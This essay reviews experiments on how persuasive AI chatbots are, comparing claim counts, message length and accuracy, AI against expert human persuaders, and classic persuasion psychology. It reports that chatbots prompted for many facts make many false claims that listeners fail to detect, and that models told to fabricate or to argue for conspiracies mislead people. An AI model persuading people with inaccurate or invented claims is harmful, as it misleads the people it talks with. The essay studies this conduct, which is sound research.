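Hackenburg and colleagues report that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a difference of 3 points. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%, or 3.60 points. They take this as evidence that dialogue itself is persuasive. But the conversations averaged seven turns, so even at 100 words per reply, participants would have read 700 words instead of 200. GPT-4.5 made about 22 claims per conversation under the information prompt. To fit those into 200 words, it would have to make a claim every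 nine words.

So the comparison changes both the interaction and the amount of material. In a conversation, the chatbot can answer objections and the participant has to put her own thoughts into words, but she also receives several times as much material. We can't tell from the 41% and 52% figures which of the two changes matters more.

A fairer comparison holds the content fixed. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election. Prebunking means refuting a false rumor before people encounter it. An AI wrote the refutations, and participants either read them as an article or went through the same content with a chatbot. A placebo group got material on unrelated voting topics. Afterwards, everyone read real articles that spread rumors about non-citizens voting or dead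 people on the voter rolls, and rated how much they believed the rumors.

The article reduced belief in the rumors about as much as the chatbot did, but the chatbot had a larger estimated effect on trust in elections in general. So the content seems to explain most of the change in a specific factual belief, while the exchange itself may have added to the effect on a broader attitude. Support for a policy is arguably closer to a broader attitude than to a factual belief.

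The design can't settle this, because only 10% of participants, roughly 540 people, were assigned the article format, and some of those read the placebo. Linegar and colleagues point out that this sample is large enough to detect a large difference between the formats but not a small one.

Another experiment leans the other way. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* recruited 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory about the attempt and discussed it with a chatbot for five turns ended up believing it 0.38 standard deviations less than those who read a fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. However, besides being the same for everyone, a fact sheet may contain fewer facts than five replies, so the number of claims could again explain part of the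 difference.

### Claims or words

If length explained the results, any long message would persuade, whatever it contained. *AI out-persuades expert humans* put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model and found that claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Word counts are exact, but claim counts contain errors. When two closely related variables are in the same regression, errors in one usually shift some of its estimated effect to the other. The errors therefore probably weakened the estimate for claims, which makes the result stronger evidence for claims than it first appears.

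Still, neither conversation length nor the number of claims was assigned at random. Long conversations usually contain many claims, so estimating the two effects separately depends on unusual conversations, such as long ones with few claims. Those probably consist of stories, questions or small talk, so they differ from the rest in more than their claim count.

When the same researchers slowed the AI to human speed and message length, it produced fewer words and fewer claims. By a rough calculation, it made more claims per hundred words, about 3.4 instead of 1.9, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. This is evidence against the density of claims as the cause. Either the total number of words or the total number of claims could still be the cause.

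The concise chatbot in *Just the facts* shows that persuasion doesn't require long messages, at least for conspiracy beliefs. But with around 160 people per version, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate loss of persuasion from shorter messages.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game with a fixed set of facts. A persuader tries to get another player to choose a specific one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three attributes, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, while the other player lacks four. If she learns a certain two of these, she should prefer the persuader's proposal, but if she learns all four, she should prefer a different one. An extra fact can therefore make the persuader fail, so success depends on choosing the right facts to reveal.

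In a persuasion game, OpenAI's o3 persuaded human players more often than human persuaders did, although both had the same facts. Its advantage was statistically clear when the persuaders could see what the other player knew and wanted. An AI can therefore out-persuade people without knowing more than they do. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric explains part of o3's advantage. The persuaders wrote their messages freely, so the game did not control how much they wrote about the facts they had.

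To separate claims from words, researchers would have to assign both at random:

| | 50 words per reply | 250 words per reply |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per reply | A | B |
| Five claims per reply | C | D |

If the number of claims matters, C should persuade more than A, and D more than B. If only length matters, B should persuade more than A, and D more than C, with no difference between A and C or between B and D. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the prompt but did not fix the length or the number of claims. Lin and colleagues removed facts without fixing the length. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested brevity and the removal of evidence in separate versions of their conversation.

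This design is hard to carry out because chatbots don't reliably write to a given length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, some models kept overshooting the target for short messages and others kept undershooting it, so the researchers reset the target every day according to the average so far. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through and the goal was 51, the next target would be 41. This controls the average length but not the length of each message.

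Cell B is harder to write. A 250-word reply with a single claim needs about 200 words of filler, and any filler has its own effects. Stories might persuade people, repetition might bore them, and general reasoning might do either. The difference between B and D would then show only how facts compare with that particular filler, so the experiment would need at least two kinds to show how much the choice matters.

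## Why claim-dense conversations contain more errors

The claim count includes both true and false claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues rated their accuracy separately. The prompts and models that produced the most claims also tended to produce the largest share of errors.

### How the researchers rated accuracy

After GPT-4o extracted the claims, a version of it with web search checked each one. It gave every claim a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), wrote a short justification and linked to any sources it used. For most of their results, Hackenburg and colleagues report the share of claims that scored above 50. If four claims scored 95, 80, 55 and 20, for example, 75% would count as accurate, and the average score would be 62.5. This measure treats a claim at 55 the same as one at 95, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with the full scale.

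The two professional fact-checkers who counted the claims in 198 messages also scored the messages' accuracy. Their average score for each message correlated with the search model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88). Like the correlation for claim counts, this one comes from the same deliberately varied messages and can't show whether the search model is consistently harsher than people. The ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing errors between prompts than for measuring the exact share of errors.

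A true but obscure claim could get a low score because the search finds nothing to support it. The information prompt tells chatbots to prefer facts the user is unlikely to know, so some of the apparent errors under that prompt may be true claims that were hard to verify.

### How much accuracy fell

Across all models and prompts, the average accuracy score was 77, and 81% of claims counted as accurate. Among the open models, which all had the same post-training, larger models were more accurate. Among the commercial models, size did not reliably predict accuracy. In experiment 2, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5.

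The information prompt reduced accuracy most in the most persuasive models. The table lists accuracy and claim counts for the same conversations. The last column is a rough calculation from the other four.

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Accurate | Claims, information prompt | Accurate | Accuracy of the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), experiment 3 | 9.4 | 78% | 27.8 | 62% | about 54% |
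| GPT-4.5, experiment 2 | 8.0 | 70% | 21.2 | 56% | about 48% |
| GPT-4.5, experiment 3 | 8.3 | 82% | 22.3 | 72% | about 66% |

Without the information prompt, GPT-4o made 9.4 claims, of which 78%, or about 7.3, were accurate. With it, GPT-4o made 27.8 claims, of which 62%, or about 17.2, were accurate. The prompt therefore added 18.4 claims but only about 9.9 accurate ones, so roughly half of the additional claims were wrong. This assumes that the prompt did not change the accuracy of the first nine claims, but it may have made all the claims slightly less accurate. These estimates are also approximate because the accuracy figures are averages over conversations and exclude conversations without claims.

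Even so, participants who talked with the fact-heavy GPT-4o heard more than twice as many accurate claims as the others. They also heard about five times as many inaccurate ones, 10.6 compared with 2.1.

The two rows for GPT-4.5 show how uncertain the exact accuracy levels are. Both experiments drew on the same set of issues, and the model made almost the same number of claims in each, but its accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points higher in experiment 3. OpenAI may have changed the model or the search tool in between, or the checker may have rated the two batches differently. The drop in accuracy within each experiment, 14 points in one and 10 in the other, is more reliable than the accuracy levels themselves.

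To estimate how persuasive AI could be when several factors are combined, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a prediction method to pick the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and personalization. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims in a maximally persuasive conversation and about one in an average one. (In the preprint, the figures for the most persuasive conversations were 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

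The 16.0% figure is lower than the 19% of all claims that were inaccurate, probably because it is an average over conversations, which gives each conversation the same weight. The share of all claims gives more weight to conversations with many claims, and those conversations were less accurate.

### Whether errors persuade or come with the volume

False claims may be more persuasive than true ones, because a chatbot that isn't limited to the truth can invent the statistic it needs to answer an objection. If so, persuasive chatbots would be inaccurate because false claims work better, and correcting them would make them less persuasive.

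Alternatively, the errors could result from asking for so many claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers on the project, says that a chatbot asked for an enormous number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and turn to worse ones. He says that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. If he is right, a developer could remove many of the errors without losing much persuasion, as long as accurate claims could take their place.

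Errors might also rise with volume because claims become more specific. "Many families in Northby spend a lot on travel" is hard to get wrong, but "38% of families in Northby spend more than a tenth of their income on travel" is wrong if the real figure is 24%. A language model can write a plausible percentage whether or not any survey has found it, so prompting it for data may produce errors even on subjects with plenty of good facts. Accuracy fell under the information prompt even though it specifies high-quality facts as well as many of them. The experiments can't show whether the errors come from a shortage of facts or from the demand for detail, but in either case they are a by-product of prompting for many facts.

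The averages for each prompt and model fit either explanation, because persuasion and errors rise together under both. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition to experiment 2 in which they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The comparison group talked with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

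This is evidence against the idea that false claims are more persuasive, but it is weak because the instruction changed so little. If the chatbot made ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is a quarter of one false claim. Suppose that an accurate claim adds 0.3 points and a false one three times as much, 0.9. Replacing a quarter of a claim would then add only

$$0.25 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 0.15 \text{ points}$$

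The margin of error in this comparison was about one point either way, so the experiment was too imprecise to detect such an effect. But the result makes it unlikely that ordering this model to lie gives a persuader a large advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the question across all their conditions with a regression of this form:

$$\text{attitude change} = a + b \times (\text{total claims}) + d \times (\text{inaccurate claims})$$

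Each inaccurate claim appears in both counts, so an accurate claim changes attitudes by $b$ and an inaccurate one by $b + d$. If false claims were more persuasive, $d$ would be positive, but it was not significantly above zero in any of the experiments.

If $d$ is zero, an inaccurate claim persuades people exactly as well as an accurate one. The errors are a by-product in the sense that the chatbot doesn't need them to persuade, but they still change people's minds.

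The regression could also have missed a moderate advantage for false claims, because conditions with many claims usually have many inaccurate ones, which makes the two effects hard to estimate separately. Accuracy was not randomly assigned either. Still, neither test showed any sign that errors help persuade people, and the by-product explanation fits the steep drop in accuracy under the information prompt without further assumptions.

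### Training that raised accuracy

In their abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues write that the methods that increased persuasiveness also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". Their results for the two training methods, imitation of persuasive conversations and the reward model, are more mixed. The table shows how each method changed the claims, their accuracy and the persuasive effect.

| Training | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasive effect |
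|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +1.15 | −2.2 percentage points | +2.32 points |
| Imitation, open models | +0.42 | +4.9 percentage points | +0.26 points (not significant) |
| Reward model, commercial models, experiment 2 | +0.11 (not significant) | −1.2 percentage points (not significant) | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Reward model, commercial models, experiment 3 | +0.32 (borderline) | −0.3 percentage points (not significant) | +0.80 points |

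Imitation made the open models almost five percentage points more accurate, and they also made slightly more claims. A model can therefore state more facts and get a larger share of them right. The persuasive effect hardly changed, which fits the small rise in claims better than the gain in accuracy. At 0.30 points per claim, 0.42 more claims should add about 0.13 points, and the estimated change was 0.26 with a margin of error of about 0.4. If accuracy itself persuaded people, the models might have become noticeably more persuasive.

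The choice of training conversations may explain why accuracy rose. The researchers left out conversations with the least persuasive models, which were all small, and many of the remaining conversations came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By training on these, the open models may have learned to imitate a more accurate model. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers trained the reward model to predict the participant's final change in attitude, whether she would give a message a thumbs up, what she would write next and how she would rate the conversation. None of these depends on whether a claim is true unless the participant notices, so the training did not directly favor accuracy. In the open models, the reward model chose replies with more claims, and accuracy fell slightly. In the commercial models, it barely changed the number of claims or their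 accuracy, even in experiment 3, where persuasion rose. This is roughly what the by-product explanation predicts.

The largest drop in accuracy linked to training came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. The newer version was more persuasive and made far more claims, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI was not training it for political persuasion. Whatever led the model to make more factual claims seems to have also made those claims less accurate.

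### What listeners notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans* (2026) offers another test of whether accuracy matters to listeners. Across its 13 condition averages, the number of accurate claims accounts for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the total number of claims accounts for 89%.

If people ignored false claims, counting only the accurate ones should have improved the prediction. Suppose two persuaders each make 30 claims, of which 27 are accurate for the first and 15 for the second. The total count predicts that they will be equally persuasive, while the accurate count predicts that the first will be much more persuasive. The averages fit the total count more closely. But there are only thirteen averages, so one or two unusual conditions could produce much of the gap between 89% and 75%.

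After the conversations, participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims, so that share accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

The correlation may understate what people notice. A participant can think her partner is mistaken without thinking he lied. In a conversation with only two claims, the share of errors can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is a crude measure of the persuader's honesty. Even allowing for these problems, participants probably aren't good at detecting errors. Someone who hears that a policy saved £340 million in Denmark usually can't tell from the conversation whether it did.

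The learning ratings from the 2025 experiments therefore don't show that anyone knew more than before, since people can give a high rating to a conversation full of errors.

In the same 2026 study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. All of them received the information-based strategy in the attitude experiments, so different strategies can't explain the gap. Some models may have been more accurate because they made fewer claims. But if a model can follow that strategy and still be more accurate than people, prompting for many facts doesn't lead to a fixed rate of error. If listeners can't filter out the errors, accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the chatbot.

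### When the truth favors the other side

A chatbot will probably run out of accurate facts sooner when arguing for some positions than for others. There are accurate facts both for and against free buses or a higher minimum wage, but almost none that support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, by Costello and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and it raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much worse at raising belief.

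A chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory, then, seems to need inaccurate claims, because it has too little material without them. This is consistent with the results on policies, where a persuader can usually replace a false claim with a true one. But the finding that errors add nothing to persuasion comes from issues on which both sides have real evidence, which limits how far it applies.

Science News reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning positions gave more misinformation than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The difference could come from the supply of facts supporting each side, the chatbots' training data, or the sources the checking model relied on.

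Hackenburg and colleagues told a chatbot to fabricate, but they had no condition in which it was told to use only accurate claims about the same policies. Such a condition would test Rand's explanation more directly. If the chatbot made fewer errors but just as many claims, and was just as persuasive, the errors were unnecessary. If it instead made fewer claims and persuaded less, it had been running out of good facts.

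## Claim counts of AI and human persuaders

In a text chat, a chatbot can write several paragraphs in a second, while a person has to type every fact. If the number of claims drives persuasion, chatbots should beat even very good human persuaders, but lose that advantage when they have to write as little and as slowly as a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports evidence on both predictions. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the 2025 experiments, and his colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, the first three on political attitudes and the last on donations to charity.

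### The human competition

In the three political experiments, listeners each discussed one of ten British policy proposals in a chat window, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned them to a chatbot or a person who tried to persuade them, or to a control group. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The attitude scale was the same as in 2025.

The chatbots ran on commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all received the 2025 information prompt. The human persuaders could argue however they liked, and the best could win £1,000.

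| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific users | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

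The debaters' deficit grows to 6.0 points when they are compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. The canvassers were persuasive, moving listeners by 6.9 points relative to the control group, but the chatbots in the same experiment moved listeners almost twice as far.

No individual did better than the chatbots either. Of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, the most persuasive, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Members of the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points, so none of them seems to have had a rare gift for persuasion.

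The human persuaders' choice of strategy probably had little effect on the AI's lead. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. The AI led by 6.0 points in those conversations, which is in the middle of the range in the table.

### Slowing the chatbot down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, including time to read the listener's message and think. That is about 34 words a minute. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second.

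In the second experiment, the researchers added a slower chatbot called Constrained AI. The software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, with some random variation. The researchers also adjusted the prompt so that replies would average about 51 words, though the actual average was 55. Other listeners talked with the ordinary chatbot or with one of 43 debaters who had returned after a round of coaching.

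The ordinary chatbot was 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters. The difference between the slow chatbot and the debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slow chatbot made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37.

Because the software assigned listeners to the two chatbots at random, the limits on speed and length must have caused the loss. Conversations with both chatbots averaged about six and a half turns, so the loss didn't come from listeners leaving early. It's less clear which limit was responsible, because the experiment had no chatbot that sent short replies immediately or long ones after a wait. Someone who waits a minute and a half for every reply may turn to another tab, and a good argument might then have less effect.

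Listeners' ratings of their partner provide limited evidence here. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated the slow chatbot than the ordinary one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Change |
|---|---|
| How strong the partner's arguments were | about −11.8 |
| How much the listener learned | about −11.8 |
| How understood the listener felt | −6.8 |
| How enjoyable the conversation was | −6.4 |
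| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

The two ratings about information fell almost twice as far as those about warmth and enjoyment, as one would expect if the limits mainly took information away. If they had mainly bored people, enjoyment would presumably have fallen most. But all four ratings fell, and people who are less persuaded may rate everything about a conversation lower. The gap of about five points between the two kinds of rating is therefore better evidence of lost information than the full drop of 11.8.

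The platform's rules also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could submit AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside an experiment, a campaign volunteer texting voters can paste in a prepared paragraph with six statistics. Speaking at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could also say more than four times as much in 95 seconds as these debaters wrote. Chatbots might therefore have a smaller lead over people who talk face to face, though the study did not test this.

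### Thirteen averages on one line

The 13 condition averages mentioned earlier come from the first two experiments. Some conditions were groups of people and others were AI models, including slow ones. The number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasion across these averages. That figure comes from fitting a straight line with claims on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the claims from 3 to 6 corresponds to the same change in persuasion as doubling them from 20 to 40.

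This fit could be misleading on its own. People make fewer claims and persuade less than chatbots, so any AI advantage, whatever its cause, would put the 13 points roughly on a rising line. The researchers therefore fitted people and chatbots separately, and the lines accounted for 89% of the variation among the human groups and 90% among the AI conditions.

That is better evidence, but the line for human persuaders rests on little data, because the first two experiments had only four groups of them. If each group supplies one point, four unrelated points would lie this close to some line, rising or falling, about 6% of the time. The AI conditions include the slow chatbots, which wrote fewer words as well as fewer claims, so plotting word counts instead of claim counts might give much the same line.

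In the 2025 experiments, the number of claims explained only 44% of the variability in persuasion. The rise to 89% does not mean that each claim had become more persuasive. Suppose that claims make the conditions' effects vary by a standard deviation of $c$ and that everything else adds a standard deviation of $v$. The share that claims explain is then

$$R^2 = \frac{c^2}{c^2 + v^2}$$

If $c$ and $v$ are equal, the share is 50%. If $v$ shrinks to a third of $c$ while the effect of the claims stays the same, the share rises to 90%. The 2025 experiments mixed eight prompts and several kinds of training, which could all affect persuasion in other ways. In 2026 all the chatbots had the same prompt, which probably made $v$ smaller.

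### What happens to the AI's lead once claims are included

A regression can test more directly whether claims account for the AI's lead over people. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

$$\text{attitude afterwards} = a + h \times \text{human} + k \times \ln(\text{claims}) + \text{other terms}$$

where "human" is 1 if the persuader was a person and 0 if it was a chatbot. The other terms include the listener's attitude before the conversation and the issue. This label exists only in the calculation, because listeners didn't know what they were talking to. Without the claims term, $h$ would be several points below zero, since people persuaded less than chatbots. With it, $h$ compares people and chatbots that made the same number of claims. If $h$ then moves close to zero, the difference in claims is large enough to account for the AI's lead.

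Without the slow chatbot, $h$ was −0.9 points (95% interval −3.0 to 1.1), statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the slow chatbot, $h$ was +1.4 points (−0.1 to 3.0). Adding the canvassers' conversations from the third experiment didn't change the conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans* describes the pattern as consistent with claims accounting for much of the AI's advantage.

This is a reasonable reading, but the first estimate depends heavily on the logarithm. The ordinary chatbots averaged about 37 claims per conversation and the debaters only a handful, so few conversations in one group have a close match in the other. The regression therefore assumes a curve across the gap, and a different curve could give a different $h$. Adding the slow chatbot, with its 12 claims, helps to fill the gap. $h$ then becomes positive and nearly statistically significant, which would mean that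 people persuade slightly better than chatbots that make the same number of claims.

### Debaters with a few more facts

The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, look through their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Afterwards, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. If both figures describe the same change in averages, the debaters made about 3.0 claims per conversation before coaching (1.6 / 0.54) and 4.6 after.

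The next table compares the debaters with the two chatbots. The debaters' claim counts come from that division. The words per conversation are also rough, because they are the average reply length multiplied by the average number of turns.

| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 280 | about 4.6 | about 60 |
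| Slow chatbot | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 350 | about 12 | about 29 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | about 52 |

The ordinary chatbot made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters, mostly because it wrote about seven times as many words. Its number of claims per word was not much higher than theirs.

After coaching, the debaters wrote slightly more slowly, going from 54 words in 95 seconds to 59 words in 110 seconds. They seem to have learned to use more of their words for facts.

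Coaching did not make the human persuaders significantly more persuasive. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, and the difference of 1.9 could be chance. This doesn't count against the claims explanation, because the expected gain was tiny. Going from the humans' 4.6 claims to the ordinary chatbot's 37 takes three doublings, so the chatbot's lead of 4.1 points is about 1.4 points per doubling. A 54% increase in claims is about 0.6 of a doubling and should add only 0.9 points. With around a thousand conversations before coaching and a thousand after, the margin of error is probably close to two points, which is larger than the expected gain.

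The tie with the slow chatbot is harder to explain. Its 12 claims lie almost halfway between 4.6 and 37 on the logarithmic scale, so its persuasive effect should also have been about halfway between those of the debaters and the ordinary chatbot:

| Comparison | Expected from claims alone | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow chatbot's lead over coached debaters | about 1.9 points | 0.0 points | −1.7 to 1.6 |
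| Ordinary chatbot's lead over slow chatbot | about 2.2 points | 4.2 points | 2.8 to 5.5 |

Both expected values fall outside the intervals. Either the slow chatbot persuaded less than expected from its number of claims, or the debaters persuaded more than expected from theirs. This discrepancy also makes $h$ positive in the regression.

Persuasion might not grow with the logarithm of claim count, but a linear relationship fits only some of the data. If every claim added the same amount, 4.1 points over 32 additional claims would be about 0.13 points per claim. The slow chatbot would then lead the debaters by only 0.9 points, which is consistent with the observed result. But the AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6, so the debaters were about 3.6 points more persuasive than the laypeople. At 0.13 points per claim, the debaters would have needed about 28 more claims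 than the laypeople, and they made only about three in total.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation on either curve. Total word count fits the tie better. The slow chatbot wrote only about a quarter more words than the coached debaters, so the two should have been almost equally persuasive if length were the deciding factor. This is surprising because the researchers found that claims predicted persuasion better than words when both were in the same model.

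Both results could be true if a claim needs some text around it to persuade. The slow chatbot used about 29 words per claim, and the debaters used about 60. A debater who cites the cost of a policy has room to explain why it matters to the listener, which a chatbot lacks when it has to fit two statistics into 55 words. The debaters may also have chosen their few facts better, or formed a bond with the listener that a chatbot can't.

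The debaters' counts may be low partly because the automated method missed some of their claims. People write more loosely than chatbots, and the method may not count a sentence such as "loads of families are struggling with this" as a claim. The 2025 researchers compared automated counts with those of professional fact-checkers only on messages written by GPT-4o. But undercounting alone could explain the tie only if the method missed about 60% of the debaters' claims, which seems like a lot.

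The two-by-two experiment outlined earlier, which varies length and the number of claims separately, would help settle this if the chatbot also kept to human typing speed. If 12 claims in 350 words persuade no better than five, some of the effect credited to the claims would be better credited to the explanations around them.

### Length, complexity and certainty

Other researchers have explained AI's lead over people without counting claims. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* had participants debate either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details such as the participant's age or politics. When one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with these details won 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement, which is the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%. In the 2025 experiments,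 personalization added less than half a point, far less than any of the leads in the table of human persuaders, which suggests that tailoring arguments to a profile explains little of AI's lead.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point to length, complexity and certainty to explain why an LLM persuaded people more often than humans did. They gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. On each question, a persuader argued for one of the answers, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The study paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time.

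Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and its sentences were twice as long. By a common formula, a reader needs about eight years of schooling to follow Claude's text and three and a half to follow the human text. Liu and colleagues suggest that this style may make the writer seem like an expert. Claude also used more maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that claim the highest degree of something.

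To see which of these features mattered, Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which multiplies the difference between AI and human use of a feature by how strongly the feature is associated with success. For example, Claude's score for maximizers was 0.15 higher than the human score, and each one-unit increase was associated with a success rate 10.4 percentage points higher, so maximizers account for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead.

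| Feature | Points of Claude's lead, tested alone | Points of Claude's lead, tested with four other features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6.5 (−0.02 to 12.2) | 4.8 (−1.4 to 10.9) |
| Maximizers | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.7) |

When all the features were tested together, only maximizers were statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's lead may come partly from its willingness to sound extremely confident. The estimate for words is more than three times as large but much less certain, for the same reason as in the 2026 regression. Claude wrote about 620 more words than people over the whole quiz, so few human persuaders wrote as much as Claude did, and the data can hardly separate the effect of words from the effect of being Claude. Maximizers look more important than words because their effect, though smaller, is estimated more precisely.

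The results for DeepSeek v3 are another reason to doubt that expressing certainty matters much. The model used maximizers even more often than Claude, but its overall success rate was not significantly higher than that of people. In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots were more persuasive than the human persuaders even though they used fewer maximizers.

Each study's finding may be correct for its own task. Someone arguing about a trivia question has little evidence to offer, and the listener wants a quick answer, so the persuader may rely mostly on a confident tone. A 14-minute conversation about public policy has room for dozens of facts, and confident words like "absolutely" probably add little to them.

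Claude's lead in the quiz also shrank with practice, from about 13 points on the first question by about one point with each further question, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders' success did not change. Message length doesn't easily explain this, unless Claude's messages became shorter as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues found that after a quiz taker had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's advice, Claude's success rate with that person dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude, which is easier when they may know the answer.

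Neither study properly tested the effect of complex language. Liu and colleagues measured reading level but did not include it in their mediation models, where word count was the closest substitute. Long words and statistics also tend to occur together. For example, "a 12% reduction in particulate emissions" is harder to read than "the air got cleaner" and makes a more specific claim. To separate their effects, a study would need a chatbot to state the same facts in simple language to some listeners and in technical language to others.

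## The number of arguments and the amount of evidence in earlier persuasion research

When psychologists varied the number of arguments in persuasive messages, those with more arguments usually persuaded people more. Tormala and Petty (2007) describe this "numerosity effect" as well established, "up to some reasonable limit". Psychologists were unsure why it occurred. Readers might weigh each argument and find more to agree with in a longer message, or they might only notice that the message is long and conclude that the writer has a good case.

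A chatbot that makes many claims would persuade both readers who judge the quality of the claims and readers who go by how many there are. If the claims were poor, it would persuade only the second group.

### Weighing arguments and counting them

The best-known account of this difference is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. Elaboration is the amount of careful thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) illustrates it with a message from the US Treasury secretary in favor of a tax increase. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and works out what she would owe under the new system. Another supports the proposal because she trusts the secretary, or rejects it because it is a tax increase. Most people fall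 between these extremes.

How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated if the issue affects them personally or if they enjoy thinking hard. They are more able if they know the subject, and less able if something distracts them or the text is hard to understand. With enough motivation and ability, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. Their attitudes then follow from their own thoughts about the arguments, so strong arguments persuade them and weak ones can put them off.

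In the elaboration likelihood model, people who lack the motivation or ability to think about a message take the peripheral route. They rely on cues, such as an expert or attractive speaker, instead of examining the arguments. The number of arguments is also a cue, because people who are thinking little may "simply count the number of items of information" (Petty, 2020, slides). The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route, in which people do examine the arguments, last longer and are harder to reverse.

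*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) was an early test that used expertise as the cue. Undergraduates were given strong or weak arguments for a proposal from a more or less expert source. How far they agreed depended on the quality of the arguments when the proposal would affect them personally, and on the source's expertise when it would not.

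### Length implies strength

In Shelly Chaiken's similar heuristic-systematic model, people examine a message's content when they process it systematically, and apply rules of thumb learned from experience when they process it heuristically. Examples of these rules are "experts are usually right" and "I generally agree with people I like". A rule that matters for chatbots is "length implies strength", the assumption that a long message has a lot of support.

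The rule that a longer message has a stronger case behind it often works, since someone with a good case usually has more to say. It fails when producing more material takes the speaker no effort. *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) found that people who could recall little about the issue relied on this rule and agreed more with longer messages, while people who could recall a lot paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

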